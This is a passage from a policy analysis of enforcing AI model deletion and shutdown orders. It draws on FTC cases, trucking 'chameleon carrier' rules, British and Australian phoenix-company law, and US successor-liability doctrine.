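*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) also lists FTC deletion cases against Amazon's Ring, which makes home cameras, and Kurbo, a Weight Watchers service. Everalbum and Rite Aid agreed to their orders, so neither case tested whether the FTC could win a deletion order against a company that contested it.

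The FTC has since become less keen on the remedy, and does not appear to have ordered anyone to delete a model in 2025 or 2026. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained open. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid over allegations that it had given another company nearly three million users' photos in breach of its own privacy policy, but the settlement only prohibits future misrepresentations. In June the FTC did order an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach that affected more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

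Clarifai, which sells face recognition, obtained OkCupid's photos in 2014. The FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so the public has only the company's word that the models are gone.

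### What can show that no copy survives?

An investigator who finds a copy of a model has proved that it exists, but proving that no copies remain requires ruling out every place where somebody might have put one. A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Face recognition models are usually much smaller.

A company may also have months of warning before it must delete a model. Everalbum settled on 11 January 2021 and had until 5 August, 206 days later, to delete its models. Nothing suggests that it misused the time, but a dishonest company could have made a copy during that period and sworn that it had deleted the rest.

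The most direct check is for an examiner to search the company's drives, backups and cloud accounts for the model's files. On many disks, deletion removes only the record of where a file is, and its contents remain until something overwrites them. The examiner must therefore also check that nobody can recover the deleted files. If the company encrypted every copy, it can make them all unreadable by destroying the key. But it had to decrypt the model to run it, and someone may have saved a decrypted copy. The search would also miss a copy on an engineer's home computer.

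Access logs can help an investigator find copies of the model. If they show that three engineers downloaded the weights in the month before the order, the investigator knows whose machines to examine. The logs cannot show what an engineer did with the file afterwards, and they are only as reliable as the company that keeps them. A regulator should therefore secure the logs before telling the company that it wants the model deleted.

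Auditors can check whether the company's current products descend from the deleted model, using training records and the lineage tests that compare weights or answers. Under the Everalbum order, the FTC can demand records and further sworn reports within ten days, and its staff can pose as customers without warning. These powers could well expose a company that kept selling the old model under a new name, but they would be much less likely to reveal a copy kept in reserve.

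The best source on a hidden copy is often a person who knows about it. The Everalbum order requires the company, for ten years, to give the order to its directors and relevant managers and collect signed acknowledgements, so that they know what the company promised. The FTC may interview anyone connected with the company who agrees to talk. But if nobody comes forward, the regulator has learned little, because the only person who knows about a copy may be the one who made it.

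The threat of prosecution for perjury gives whoever signs the statement a strong reason to ask questions first. But perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, and an executive who doesn't know about an engineer's private copy has not committed it. The threat also depends on the chance of detection. If a company thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that anyone will find its copy, a $10 million penalty has an expected cost of $200,000, which may be far less than the model is worth.

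A regulator that used all these methods could be fairly confident that the company had stopped selling the model, but much less confident that nobody had kept a copy. That is usually enough in a privacy case, because the company profits little from a model it doesn't dare sell. It is not enough for a model that can help someone attack a power grid, which is dangerous even if only one person has it.

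Once a model has been published, a company's oath that it destroyed the model is almost worthless. The company could truthfully swear that it had destroyed all its own copies while thousands of other people kept theirs. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that open-sourced a model it had to delete.

### Deletion destroys evidence

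After a regulator orders a model off the market, investigators may need it to reproduce what it did, people suing the company may need it to show that it used their data, and the company may need it back if it wins an appeal. The FTC has already reopened and set aside one AI order, its 2024 settlement with the generative AI company Rytr, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. If that order had required Rytr to destroy a model, setting the order aside would not have brought the model back.

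Deletion also makes surviving copies harder to recognise. A regulator can keep a hash of the deleted file, but a hash identifies only exact copies. To compare a suspect model's weights with the original's, the regulator needs the original. Before the deletion, it could record the model's replies to several thousand secret prompts and later compare them with a suspect service's replies, without keeping the dangerous file.

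The Everalbum order resolves the conflict by letting the company postpone deleting material that a government agency requests or that the law requires it to keep, including evidence in a pending lawsuit. The company must describe what it is keeping and why, delete it within 30 days after the obligation ends, and submit another sworn statement. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, would instead require a company to preserve a model's weights after an emergency shutdown. Under both approaches, the copy stays with the company that has the most to gain from using it again. Perez found that none of the forty instruments in his survey fully specifies what must be preserved after a stop.

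Under sealed custody, an independent custodian, rather than the company, would hold one encrypted copy, and the company would destroy the rest. A court might keep half of the decryption key and the custodian the other half, so that neither could open the file alone. The judge would set a date for destroying the copy once the appeals and lawsuits were over. The Everalbum order has no such arrangement. Software companies already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, in which a third party holds source code and releases it to a customer if the supplier fails.

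Custody also has drawbacks. The custodian would become a target for thieves, and investigators would need a secure computer powerful enough to run the model. Custody would not reveal hidden copies either. It seems worth it for a dangerous model whose behaviour is still under investigation, but hardly for a face recognition model when the only dispute is about consent and nobody has appealed.

### Is deletion too harsh, or too easy to shrug off?

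One objection is that deletion can penalise a company far out of proportion to its offence. Under a definition like Everalbum's, a small amount of unlawful data means the whole model must be deleted, even if it would have worked equally well without that data. The law firm Debevoise (2021) raised the alternatives of having the owner pay a penalty or compensation, or giving the people whose data it misused a share in the model.

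Another possibility is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) says this could in principle be cheaper and more precise than destroying the model, but that a regulator would have to consider whether a given method is feasible and effective.

*Position* (2026) argues that model deletion is justified because milder remedies make breaking the law profitable. Training spreads the influence of data throughout a model's parameters, so a company that deletes only the data keeps most of what it gained. Suppose a licence for the data costs $5 million, and a company that takes the data without permission has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and fined $4 million. The expected cost of taking it is $2 million, which is less than the price of the licence. If the company would also lose a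 model worth $20 million when caught, the expected cost rises to $12 million and the licence is cheaper.

This argument for deletion is good when a company deliberately took data its model depended on, but much weaker when a few unlawful records entered a huge dataset by accident. Payment would be a fairer remedy in the second case.

Other critics think deletion achieves too little. A legal commentary on LexBlog argues that large companies can absorb the loss of a model or two, collect new data and rebuild within days or weeks, while smaller competitors cannot. The Rite Aid case gives some support to the view that deletion can be symbolic, because the company said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*.

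*Real Risks of Fake Data* counters that companies that once risked a fairly small fine now risk losing a vital asset. In some cases, a fine is not even possible. Reuters reports that the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleged against OkCupid. The largest language models also cost more to rebuild than the face recognition models in these cases.

A company that rebuilds its model with properly licensed data has done what a privacy regulator wanted. But if a regulator ordered a model destroyed because it could write working attack code, and the rebuilt model can write it too, the order achieved little more than a delay.

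## How do regulators catch companies that close and reopen under another name?

A stop or deletion order names a company, and the people behind it can respond by forming another. American road-safety officials have been dealing with this for years. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees trucking, bus and removal firms that work across state lines. It calls a firm that returns under a new identity a "reincarnated carrier", though people in the industry usually say "chameleon carrier". Britain and Australia approach the same tactic mainly through insolvency law, where the usual victims are unpaid creditors.

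### The Sherman bus crash

On 8 August 2008, a coach taking 55 passengers from Houston to a religious festival in Missouri broke through a bridge railing in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 of them. The National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Motorcoach Run-Off-The-Bridge and Rollover*, attributes the crash to the failure of a front tyre that had run for a long time at low pressure.

The operator, Iguala BusMex, had applied to FMCSA only 12 days earlier for permission to carry passengers. Its owner also owned Angel Tours, which operated from the same address. FMCSA had ordered Angel Tours off the road on 23 June after an inspection found, among other things, that it used drivers without current medical certificates. The two firms had the same routes, customers, coaches and drivers.

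At the time, FMCSA did not compare new applications with its records of banned firms. A banned carrier could apply online with its old name, address and phone number and still get approval, according to *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Immediately after the crash, FMCSA began vetting every application from bus companies that carry paying passengers, and it added household removal firms in April 2009.

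Better vetting would not have kept this coach off the road. Iguala BusMex ran the trip without FMCSA approval, which it had not received because it had not proved that it was insured. Drivers' logbooks showed that Angel Tours had also kept running trips after the June order. NTSB investigators concluded that screening would not succeed until FMCSA consistently enforced its orders against the old firms.

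### What the 2012 rule does

FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) created a procedure for companies that reopen under another name, 49 CFR 386.73. It lets a senior official issue an out-of-service order, which bars a firm from operating. The official must find that someone ran the firm, or tried to, under a new identity or as an affiliate to escape an order, a legal requirement, a penalty, an enforcement action or a bad safety record.

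A firm counts as reincarnated if there is "substantial continuity" between it and an earlier firm, so that it merely continues the earlier one. It counts as an affiliate if the two firms are under common ownership or control. The affiliate test covers an owner who keeps two firms open and moves trucks from one to the other when the first gets into trouble.

The rule lists 13 factors that the official may consider. Two of them concern motive: whether someone created the new firm to evade the rules, and how bad the old firm's safety record was. The other 11 concern continuity:

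- the price the new firm paid for the old one's assets
- the dates on which one firm started and the other stopped
- shared owners
- shared managers
- shared addresses, phone numbers or email addresses
- the same vehicles
- the same insurance policies
- the same drivers and other staff
- the same premises and other physical assets
- the same customers and type of work
- similar names and advertising

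No factor has a fixed weight, and the official may consider others. A trade association for explosives manufacturers and distributors objected that some of its members legitimately run several fleets under common ownership and might show all 11 signs of continuity. FMCSA replied that such a firm had nothing to fear unless it had set up the arrangement to avoid regulation.

Intent was the most disputed part of the rule. A safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, wanted FMCSA to consider only whether evasion had resulted, because motives are hard to prove. The American Trucking Associations wanted intent to count more than anything else. FMCSA rejected both ideas. It would compare an owner's stated business reason with the rest of the evidence, so offering a reason would not be enough to escape. This is a sensible compromise, since the evidence of purpose in these cases is mostly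 circumstantial. Such evidence can still be strong, as when an owner registers a second firm a week after an out-of-service order.

An order takes effect 21 days after FMCSA serves it, unless the firm requests a review within 15 days. A timely request automatically suspends the order, although FMCSA can ask the reviewing official to lift the suspension for good cause. If both sides use all the time the rule allows for evidence and argument, the decision comes about 75 days after the order, and the firm can keep operating until then. The review covers only factual and procedural errors. A firm that accepts the finding but has since fixed its problems must petition separately to have the order withdrawn.

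FMCSA can also merge the two firms' records, whether or not it stops the new firm from operating. The new firm then carries the old one's violations and crashes, and a later offence counts as a repeat. Merging is much less drastic than closure, but it still removes most of what the owner hoped to gain by starting again. It suits a firm that has become reasonably safe but shouldn't be treated as new.

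A few weeks after FMCSA published the rule, Congress also banned the use of common ownership, management, control or family relationships to hide a history of violations, according to *Chameleon Carriers* (2026), an article by two lawyers at the firm Benesch. Covering family relationships closes a gap, because an owner can register the new company in a spouse's name.

### How many carriers do this?

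FMCSA does not know how many reincarnated carriers there are, and to find out it would have to investigate tens of thousands of new applicants every year. In 2012, GAO instead flagged new applicants whose registration details closely matched those of an earlier carrier that had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine, an out-of-service order or a bankruptcy.

The number of flagged applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. About two-thirds of that increase came from growth in total applicants, since the share flagged rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent.

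A flagged applicant is only a suspect. Carriers also re-register for ordinary reasons such as a divorce, a death or a move, and two unrelated firms may choose the same name. To check its method, GAO compared earlier carriers that had a motive to evade with those that had none, and found that the ones with a motive were roughly twice as likely to match a new applicant. This is good evidence that the method detects evasion, but if both groups re-register for innocent reasons at about the same rate, around half of the matches among carriers with a motive may have had an innocent explanation.

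Of the applicants GAO flagged over the six years, 18 per cent later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants. Crashes involving the flagged firms killed 217 people. The comparison probably exaggerates how much more dangerously these firms drive. GAO did not exclude applicants that never put a truck on the road, and a reopened business is more likely than a true beginner to start with vehicles, drivers and customers, so it would cover more miles. GAO also counted a past severe crash as a motive for reopening under another name. This made it more likely to flag large fleets, which have more crashes than small ones even when they drive just as carefully.

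### Enforcement in practice

Between August 2008 and May 2011, the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) vetted 5,777 applications from bus and removal firms. It approved 3,248 and rejected 1,408, while 594 applicants withdrew. The remaining 527 were removal firms that changed their applications to ones for hauling freight, which FMCSA did not vet. Officials suspected that some of these firms had switched to avoid vetting but could not be certain. Six specialists handled all the applications, about 175 a month.

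GAO judged the vetting effective mainly because it happens before approval, when the applicant has to satisfy FMCSA and FMCSA can simply refuse. After approval, FMCSA has to prove its case. In one regional office, that took 3 to 6 weeks until 2010, when an internal ruling left it unclear whether state or federal law determined if one firm could be held responsible for another. After that it took 6 to 12 months.

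Many of the companies caught after approval were caught by accident. Inspectors noticed an old registration number under fresh paint, or a logbook with another company's name on it. One Florida inspector became suspicious of a truck whose owner had written the firm's name in marker pen on a piece of cardboard.

Penalties were also weak. The fine for a first evasion was $200 to $500, while applying for operating authority cost $300. But FMCSA officials pointed out that very high fines give a carrier more reason to disappear.

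FMCSA extended its screening to all new applicants, including freight firms, in February 2016, according to GAO. It has been much less active against firms already operating. When FMCSA made the 2012 rule, it expected to use it against fewer than 50 carriers a year, about 4 per cent of the number GAO had flagged in 2010. In June 2026 the Benesch lawyers wrote that actual enforcement had been "essentially nonexistent". They did not count cases, so this is a professional impression, but it comes from people whose clients would face such enforcement.

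Regulators stopped at least one such firm within weeks. On 7 May 2022, FMCSA declared Jaypur Logistics, a Texas trucking firm with serious safety violations, an "imminent hazard" and ordered it to stop operating. Hours later, inspectors caught one of its drivers still working, and the firm gave him the registration number of another company, JPL Logistics, to finish his trip. Officials told the owner on 11 May that he could not continue under another name, but he reopened JPL two days later. He admitted this to investigators around 26 May, and FMCSA shut JPL down on 31 May, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Reincarnated Carrier Put out of Service as Imminent Hazard* (2022).

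The second order came 24 days after the first, which is fast. But FMCSA used its emergency power against imminent hazards rather than the slower procedure in the 2012 rule. It also already knew the owner, had a driver who had used both firms' numbers, and obtained a confession. The connection would have been harder to prove if the owner had put a relative in charge and kept quiet.

### The American measures of 2026

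On 3 February 2026, a truck driver hit a van in Indiana, killing four people. The truck belonged to a network of carriers with multiple identities, and reports linked the network to 91 crashes, according to Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers* (2026). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had investigators there within about a day and soon put several of the network's firms out of service.

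The agency then announced a wider campaign, described in Overdrive's *FMCSA announces rapid actions to shut down 'chameleon carriers,' CDL mills* (2026). Carriers must have a real office where officials can inspect records within 48 hours. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, complained that 200 registration numbers led to a single post office box. FMCSA also promised new rules on chameleon carriers and promoted Motus, which replaces a registration system about 40 years old. *What to expect from trucking regulations over the next 6 months* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the Motus rollout as rocky.

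Hageman's bill, the SAFE Act, would require GAO to study the problem again and FMCSA to build an automated tool that flags suspicious applications. According to the American Trucking Associations, agency staff would make the final decisions, and wrongly flagged applicants could appeal. The bill would also require an audit of whether the tool works. Transport Topics' *Senators introduce SAFE Act to target chameleon carriers* reports that two senators introduced a companion bill on 28 July, when Hageman's was still before a House subcommittee. A House committee had also included her proposal in its larger highway bill.

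A separate proposal from September, the REVOKE Act, would let the transportation secretary immediately inactivate certain registration numbers, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026). This would address the delay before automatic suspension under the 2012 rule. It would also make the quality of the secretary's evidence more important, because an honest firm could lose weeks of business before anyone corrected a mistake.

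### Britain's ban on reusing a name

A British phoenix company typically begins when a business fails owing money to suppliers and the tax authority. The directors put it into liquidation, and an insolvency practitioner sells the remaining assets to repay creditors as far as possible. The same people then carry on the business through a new company, often with a similar name, so customers hardly notice.

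Section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986 restricts the reuse of a company's name after it goes into insolvent liquidation. Anyone who was a director in the 12 months before the liquidation is banned for the next five years from helping to run a business whose name is the same as the old company's or similar enough to suggest a connection. Breaking the ban is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

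Section 217 also makes a director who breaks the ban personally liable for debts the new company ran up while they were managing it. A manager who knowingly acts on a banned director's instructions is liable too. They lose the limited liability that phoenix directors rely on, and an unpaid supplier can sue them without waiting for a prosecutor.

The courts have read the ban strictly. In *Ricketts v Ad Valorem Factors* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that "Air Equipment Company" was too similar to "Air Component Company", and the director had to pay. The ban therefore applies even to people who never meant to deceive anyone. It exempts a director who gets a court's permission, one who buys the business from the insolvency practitioner and formally notifies creditors, and one whose other company had already traded under the name for a year.

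A director who chooses a completely different name can immediately reopen the same business with the same staff without breaking section 216. The ban would also be poorly suited to enforcing a shutdown order against an AI company, because it applies only after an insolvent liquidation and the company may be solvent. If the owners pay its debts and close it, the ban never starts.

Disqualification applies to the person, so it still holds if they open a company under another name. A court can bar an unfit director of a failed company from managing any company for between 2 and 15 years, and many directors accept a ban to avoid a trial. Since 2021 the rules have also covered directors who had their company dissolved without a liquidation, which had been an easy way to avoid a liquidator's questions. A disqualified person who carries on managing a company commits a crime and becomes liable for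 its debts. Since 2020 the tax authority has also been able to make individuals personally liable for unpaid tax if they were behind at least two failed companies within five years and are now involved in a similar business.

The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, reported in 2024 that phoenix companies had cost the tax authority more than £500 million in 2022–23. Of more than 6,000 directors disqualified over several years, it found that only seven were disqualified for phoenix activity. The true number is presumably higher, since officials may record such cases under another heading, such as unpaid tax. Either way, the total number of disqualifications is a very poor measure of how often the law catches phoenix activity.

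### Australia's approach to assets and identities

Australia changed its law in 2020 to target the transfer of assets. The Corporations Act now defines a "creditor-defeating disposition" as a transfer of company property that meets two conditions:

- The company received less than the property's market value, or less than the best price it could reasonably have got in the circumstances, whichever of those is lower.
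- The transfer prevents, hinders or significantly delays the use of the property to pay creditors.

A liquidator can ask a court to undo such a transfer if the company was insolvent at the time, became insolvent because of it, or collapsed within a year as a result. The corporate regulator can also, without going to court, order the recipient to return the property. Directors who arrange these transfers, and advisers who encourage them, face up to ten years in prison.

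Suppose a company owes its creditors A$900,000 and owns equipment that would fetch A$300,000. Its director sells the equipment to a new company for A$10,000 and puts the old one into liquidation a month later. Under the 2020 law, the liquidator can recover the equipment or its value, so the creditors share roughly A$300,000 instead of A$10,000. If the new company had paid the full A$300,000, the sale would stand even though the same director ran both companies.

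Intellicomms, a translation company, did something very similar. Just before it went into liquidation, it sold its assets for about A$20,000 to a company run by its director's sister. The Supreme Court of Victoria set the sale aside in 2022, in one of the first decisions under the new law.

Parliament also introduced director identification numbers. Each director must prove their identity and receives one permanent number to use at every company. Existing directors had until November 2022 to apply, and since April 2022 new directors have needed a number before their appointment. The number makes it harder to appoint an invented person, or to appear as "J. Smith" in one company and "John Smyth" in the next. But in 2023 the government abandoned its wider plan to modernise the company registers, which made the numbers less useful for tracing people than intended. Britain began to require identity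 checks for company directors in November 2025.

The usual estimate, from the accounting firm PwC, is that potential illegal phoenix activity cost between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in 2015–16. Most of the gap between those figures comes from losses to unpaid suppliers, which PwC put at between A$1.16 billion and A$3.17 billion. These losses are hard to estimate because a phoenix company's unpaid bills look the same as those of an honest business that failed. The estimate predates both reforms, so it can't be used to judge whether they worked.

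### Screening, tracking people and undoing transfers

The best evidence is for screening at registration, though it is modest. FMCSA turned away nearly a quarter of the bus and removal firms it vetted, but some of those had merely failed to answer a letter or had other faults. GAO said in 2012 that the programme's effectiveness was still undetermined. Screening also cannot catch a firm that never applies. Honest applicants are delayed by a few weeks to a little over two months and have to answer some questions about old connections. This is tolerable if someone at the agency reads the answers, but much less so if an automated match is enough for a refusal.

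Tracking the people who run companies complements other methods because it still works when a company changes its name. No comparable figures show that identification numbers or disqualifications reduce phoenix activity, and both work poorly against an owner who appoints a relative. Proving one's identity once is a small burden for honest people, but losing the right to manage a company for ten years is severe and is justified only after someone has examined what the director did. Waiting for a second failure, as Britain's tax rule does, is a reasonable way to spare entrepreneurs who were unlucky once, but it means the rule doesn't catch phoenix operators the first time.

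Undoing transfers is the fairest method for people who start again, because a director who pays a proper price can keep the business. Court decisions such as the one on Intellicomms show that it can recover assets in particular cases, but they don't show how many transfers go unchallenged. It also depends on the liquidator having enough money to investigate a company whose owners have removed its assets. Australia has a public fund to help pay for these investigations.

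Recovering assets helps an enforcer collect a fine, which is a debt, but it does not stop the new company from doing what the old one was ordered to stop doing. To protect public safety, the enforcer has to show that the new company is the old one under another name, which is the question FMCSA's factors address.

### Signs of continuity in an AI business

FMCSA's factors translate fairly easily to AI companies. The table is an original adaptation and has no legal status.

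| Trucking factor | Sign in an AI business | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same vehicles | The new company serves weights that match the old company's private model | Both started from the same public model |
| Same drivers and staff | Most of the engineers who trained or ran the model have moved | Redundant staff found work at a competitor |
| Same owners and managers | The same people, or their relatives, own the new company or control its accounts | An investor holds shares in many AI companies |
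| Same premises and physical assets | The same cloud account, payment card or administrator logins | Both companies use the same large cloud provider |
| Same customers and type of work | Customers move together, and their software needs no changes | Customers needed a replacement quickly |
| Same addresses, name and advertising | The old web domain forwards to the new one, or the documentation is identical | The new company bought the domain openly |
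| Dates of opening and closing | The company registers just before or after an investigation or order | Start-ups are common, so some dates will coincide |
| Price paid for assets | The new company paid little or nothing for weights, code and customer lists | The assets had little lawful value |

Suppose a regulator orders company A to stop offering a coding model that it fine-tuned from a public one. A week later, company B opens with 9 of A's 12 engineers and 40 of its 50 customers. A's founder pays B's cloud bill, and B's weights are closer to A's private model than to the public original. In the same week, company C launches a coding product based on the same public model and hires two of A's engineers.

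C matches A on the ancestry of its weights, some of its staff and its timing, but the public model explains the weights and A's closure explains the hiring. A simple count of signs would ignore these explanations and make C look suspicious. B has no such explanation for the payments, the customers or the private weights. The regulator should investigate B and leave C alone unless it learns something else.

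GAO's approach of looking for a match and a motive would help here too, because a regulator can start with the few companies that face an order or an investigation and look for their successors, instead of comparing every AI start-up with every other. American regulators would first need the data, since the United States does not register AI developers. FMCSA can compare applications because every interstate carrier must register with it.

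Merging records could be useful even where closing the new company, B, would be excessive. If B inherited A's record, regulators and commercial customers could see A's incidents, failed safety tests and breaches of orders. B could keep selling products that nobody had banned, but it could not present itself as a company with no history.

### A truck cannot be in two places

The comparison with trucking fails because a company can copy model weights but not trucks. When an officer takes a truck off the road, neither the old firm nor the new one can use it, but sealing the old company's servers does not stop the new company from running a copy of the model.

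A truck that belonged to a banned carrier last month links its present operator to that carrier, if only through a sale. A copy of a public model is weaker evidence of a connection, because thousands of unrelated companies may have the same file. Weights that the old company never published are much better evidence, because somebody must have passed them on or stolen them. Investigators would want access logs and messages to find out which.

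Copying also makes transfers harder to undo. Under Australia's definition, a liquidator must show that the transfer kept property from creditors. But if a director gives the new company a copy of the weights, the old company still has its own. The creditors have lost the exclusive right to the model, which may have been most of its value, but a court would have to accept that this loss counts as keeping property from them. A $1 sale may also pass the price test, because the lawful market value of a model that a regulator has already banned may be close to zero.

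Even if the claim succeeded, the new company could return the weights and keep a copy, which it could not do with a truck. The court would have to order it to delete every copy and stop using the model, and would then have the same difficulty as the FTC in checking that the deletion was complete. At that point, evidence about people, payments and customers is more useful than another search for files, because a business cannot earn money from a hidden copy without selling something to someone.

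## When does a new owner inherit the old company's obligations?

Evidence that a new company is really the old one helps a regulator only if the law holds the new company to the old one's obligations. Those may include debts, such as an unpaid fine, and duties, such as keeping a model off the market. American courts developed most of the rules on inheriting obligations in disputes about money. The main American decision on whether an agency's order can bind a buyer comes from labour law.

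### The starting rule

When someone buys all of a company's shares, the company still owes everything it owed before. When two companies merge, the combined company takes on the debts of both. But a buyer of assets, such as equipment, software and customer lists, does not normally take on the seller's liabilities, even if it buys everything the seller has.

This rule makes businesses easier to sell. In *Welco Industries, Inc. v. Applied Companies* (1993), Ohio's Supreme Court called asset sales an important way for companies to raise cash to pay their debts. A sale at a fair price doesn't harm the seller's creditors, because the seller receives cash worth as much as the assets it sold. The sale can harm them if the price is too low, or if the seller pays the cash out to its shareholders before a claim arises.

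### The four exceptions

Most American states recognise four exceptions to the rule: assumption, de facto merger, mere continuation and fraud.

Assumption means that the buyer agreed to take on the liability. The agreement may be in the contract, or a court may infer it from what the buyer did. According to Hogan Lovells, signs of an implied agreement include a discounted price, accepting a large category of other liabilities, and continuing to insure the seller's old products. Freshfields' *Managing US risk* warns that a court may find an implied agreement even when the contract states that there is none. In the Supreme Court of California's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), the buyer of a ladder business had agreed only to pay for materials on order and to fill customers' outstanding orders. The court found that the buyer had not assumed liability for ladders the seller had already sold.

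A de facto merger is a sale that has the effect of a merger. The Supreme Court of Michigan, in *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co* (1976), set out the usual elements:

1. The seller's business continues with the same management, staff, premises and assets.
2. The buyer pays with its own shares, so the seller's shareholders become part-owners of the buyer.
3. The seller stops trading and dissolves as soon as it can.
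4. The buyer takes on the debts it must pay to keep the business running.

Some courts insist on shared ownership. Nello, an Indiana company that made utility and mobile-phone towers, defaulted on a bank loan. A private-equity firm bought the bank's rights and used them to take over Nello's assets through a new company, which kept the name, the premises, the senior managers and about 90 per cent of the staff. A contractor that Nello still owed for piping tried to collect from the new company. The contractor lost in the Indiana Supreme Court because none of the old company's shareholders owned any part of the new one (*New Nello Operating Co., LLC v. CompressAir*, 2021).

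Under the mere continuation exception, the buyer is liable if it is the old company in a new legal form. Indiana requires the two companies to share owners for this exception too. According to the Supreme Court of California, California requires that the buyer paid too little to leave anything for unsecured creditors, that at least one person was an officer, director or shareholder of both companies, or both. If a founder put the new company in a sister's name, the company might therefore escape liability in Indiana, but a token price would still meet California's requirement.

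The fraud exception covers a sale made to escape the seller's debts. A dissenting opinion in *Turner* lists an inadequate price and a lack of good faith as signs of fraud. In the Nello case, the contractor's fraud claim failed because the trial judge found that the sale had a legitimate business purpose and was the best of several bad options. According to Stradley Ronon, Pennsylvania has a fifth exception, for transfers made at an inadequate price and without provision for the seller's creditors. A creditor who relies on it may not have to prove a dishonest motive.

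The exceptions vary by state. Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* reports that Texas has abolished de facto merger and mere continuation by statute, while most states, including New York, keep all four exceptions and apply them to contract debts as well as injury claims. In 1999, the Indiana Court of Appeals said the exceptions apply only when the old company no longer exists.

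### Broader rules for people injured by a product

Charles Turner lost both hands in a power press in 1969. Five years earlier, the maker of the press, Sheridan, had sold its whole business to Harris-Intertype for $6.38 million in cash. Sheridan changed its name to Nadirehs and dissolved. A new Harris subsidiary took the Sheridan name and carried on the business.

Harris had paid in cash, so the two companies shared no owners and there was no de facto merger. The Supreme Court of Michigan decided that paying in cash should not affect the claim of someone injured by a product. Under its "continuity of enterprise" test, a court considers the other three elements of a de facto merger and whether the buyer presented itself to the public as the same company. The judges reasoned that an injured person has nobody left to sue but the buyer, whether the buyer paid in cash or shares. The test therefore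 applies only if the seller has ceased to exist.

California reached a similar result through what is known as the product-line rule. Herbert Ray fell from an Alad ladder in March 1969, seven months after its maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had paid a fair price and used the same plant, designs, staff and name. None of the four exceptions applied, but the Supreme Court of California held, for three reasons, that the buyer could be liable. The sale had virtually destroyed Ray's chance of compensation from the maker. The buyer knew enough about the ladders to estimate the risk, and could spread the cost among its own customers. It was also profiting from Alad's good reputation, so the judges thought it fair for the buyer to bear the burdens attached to that reputation.

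Neither rule is widely accepted. Law Journal Newsletters (2006) said only that "several jurisdictions" had adopted broader exceptions like these, and Florida's Supreme Court refused to adopt the product-line rule in 1982, according to PastPaperHero's *Bernard v. Kee Mfg. Co*. Courts in the states that created the rules have also limited them to product cases. A California appeal court confined the product-line rule to strict liability for defective products in *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999). Michigan's appeal court treats continuity of enterprise as a rule for product cases, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *COA says that the mere continuation exception to a successor corporation's non-liability* (2016). A regulator could not use either rule to collect a fine. Someone injured through the use of an AI model might be able to use one to sue the new owner,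 but would first have to persuade a court that the model is a product.

### When an agency's order binds the buyer

In 1963 the Golden State Bottling Company fired a driver, Kenneth Baker, for union activity. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law, ordered the company and its "successors, and assigns" to rehire him with back pay. In January 1968, with the case still in the courts, Golden State sold its soft-drink business to All American Beverages, an unrelated company. The NLRB ordered All American to rehire Baker and made both companies liable for his back pay.

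The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this in *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973). All American had bought the business knowing that the wrong was still unremedied, and had run it without interruption or substantial change. The Court thought that staff who stayed on would see a failure to rehire Baker as a continuation of the old owner's policy, and might hesitate to support a union. It also thought the cost to the buyer was fairly small. A buyer would be liable only if it knew of the wrong, so it could negotiate a lower price or make the seller promise to cover the cost, as Golden State had done.

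Executives of the old company swore that they had not told All American about the case before the sale. The hearing examiner did not believe them. The manager who fired Baker had followed the litigation closely, had taken part in the sale negotiations and was staying on to run the business. All American also did not call its own negotiators as witnesses. A regulator could make a similar argument about a founder who moves to the buyer along with the model.

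The decision rests on the NLRB's power under its own statute to order "affirmative action" that serves the purposes of labour law, so an agency regulating AI would need a comparable power. Writing "successors and assigns" into an order, as the FTC did with Everalbum, does not by itself bind a buyer, because a court must examine the buyer's relations and behaviour, and the buyer must have a hearing. The NLRB did not order All American to refrain from future violations, because All American had not committed any. A company that buys a banned model and serves it is in a different position, because it is doing what the regulator prohibited.

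The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987) shows how much a business can change and still count as the same one. A textile-dyeing company called Sterlingwale laid off its production workers in February 1982 and closed that summer. A former vice-president and the head of a major customer formed a new company, acquired most of Sterlingwale's plant and machinery, and bought some of its inventory at auction. The new company opened in September and advertised for workers in a newspaper. By January it had 55 workers, 36 of whom had worked for Sterlingwale.

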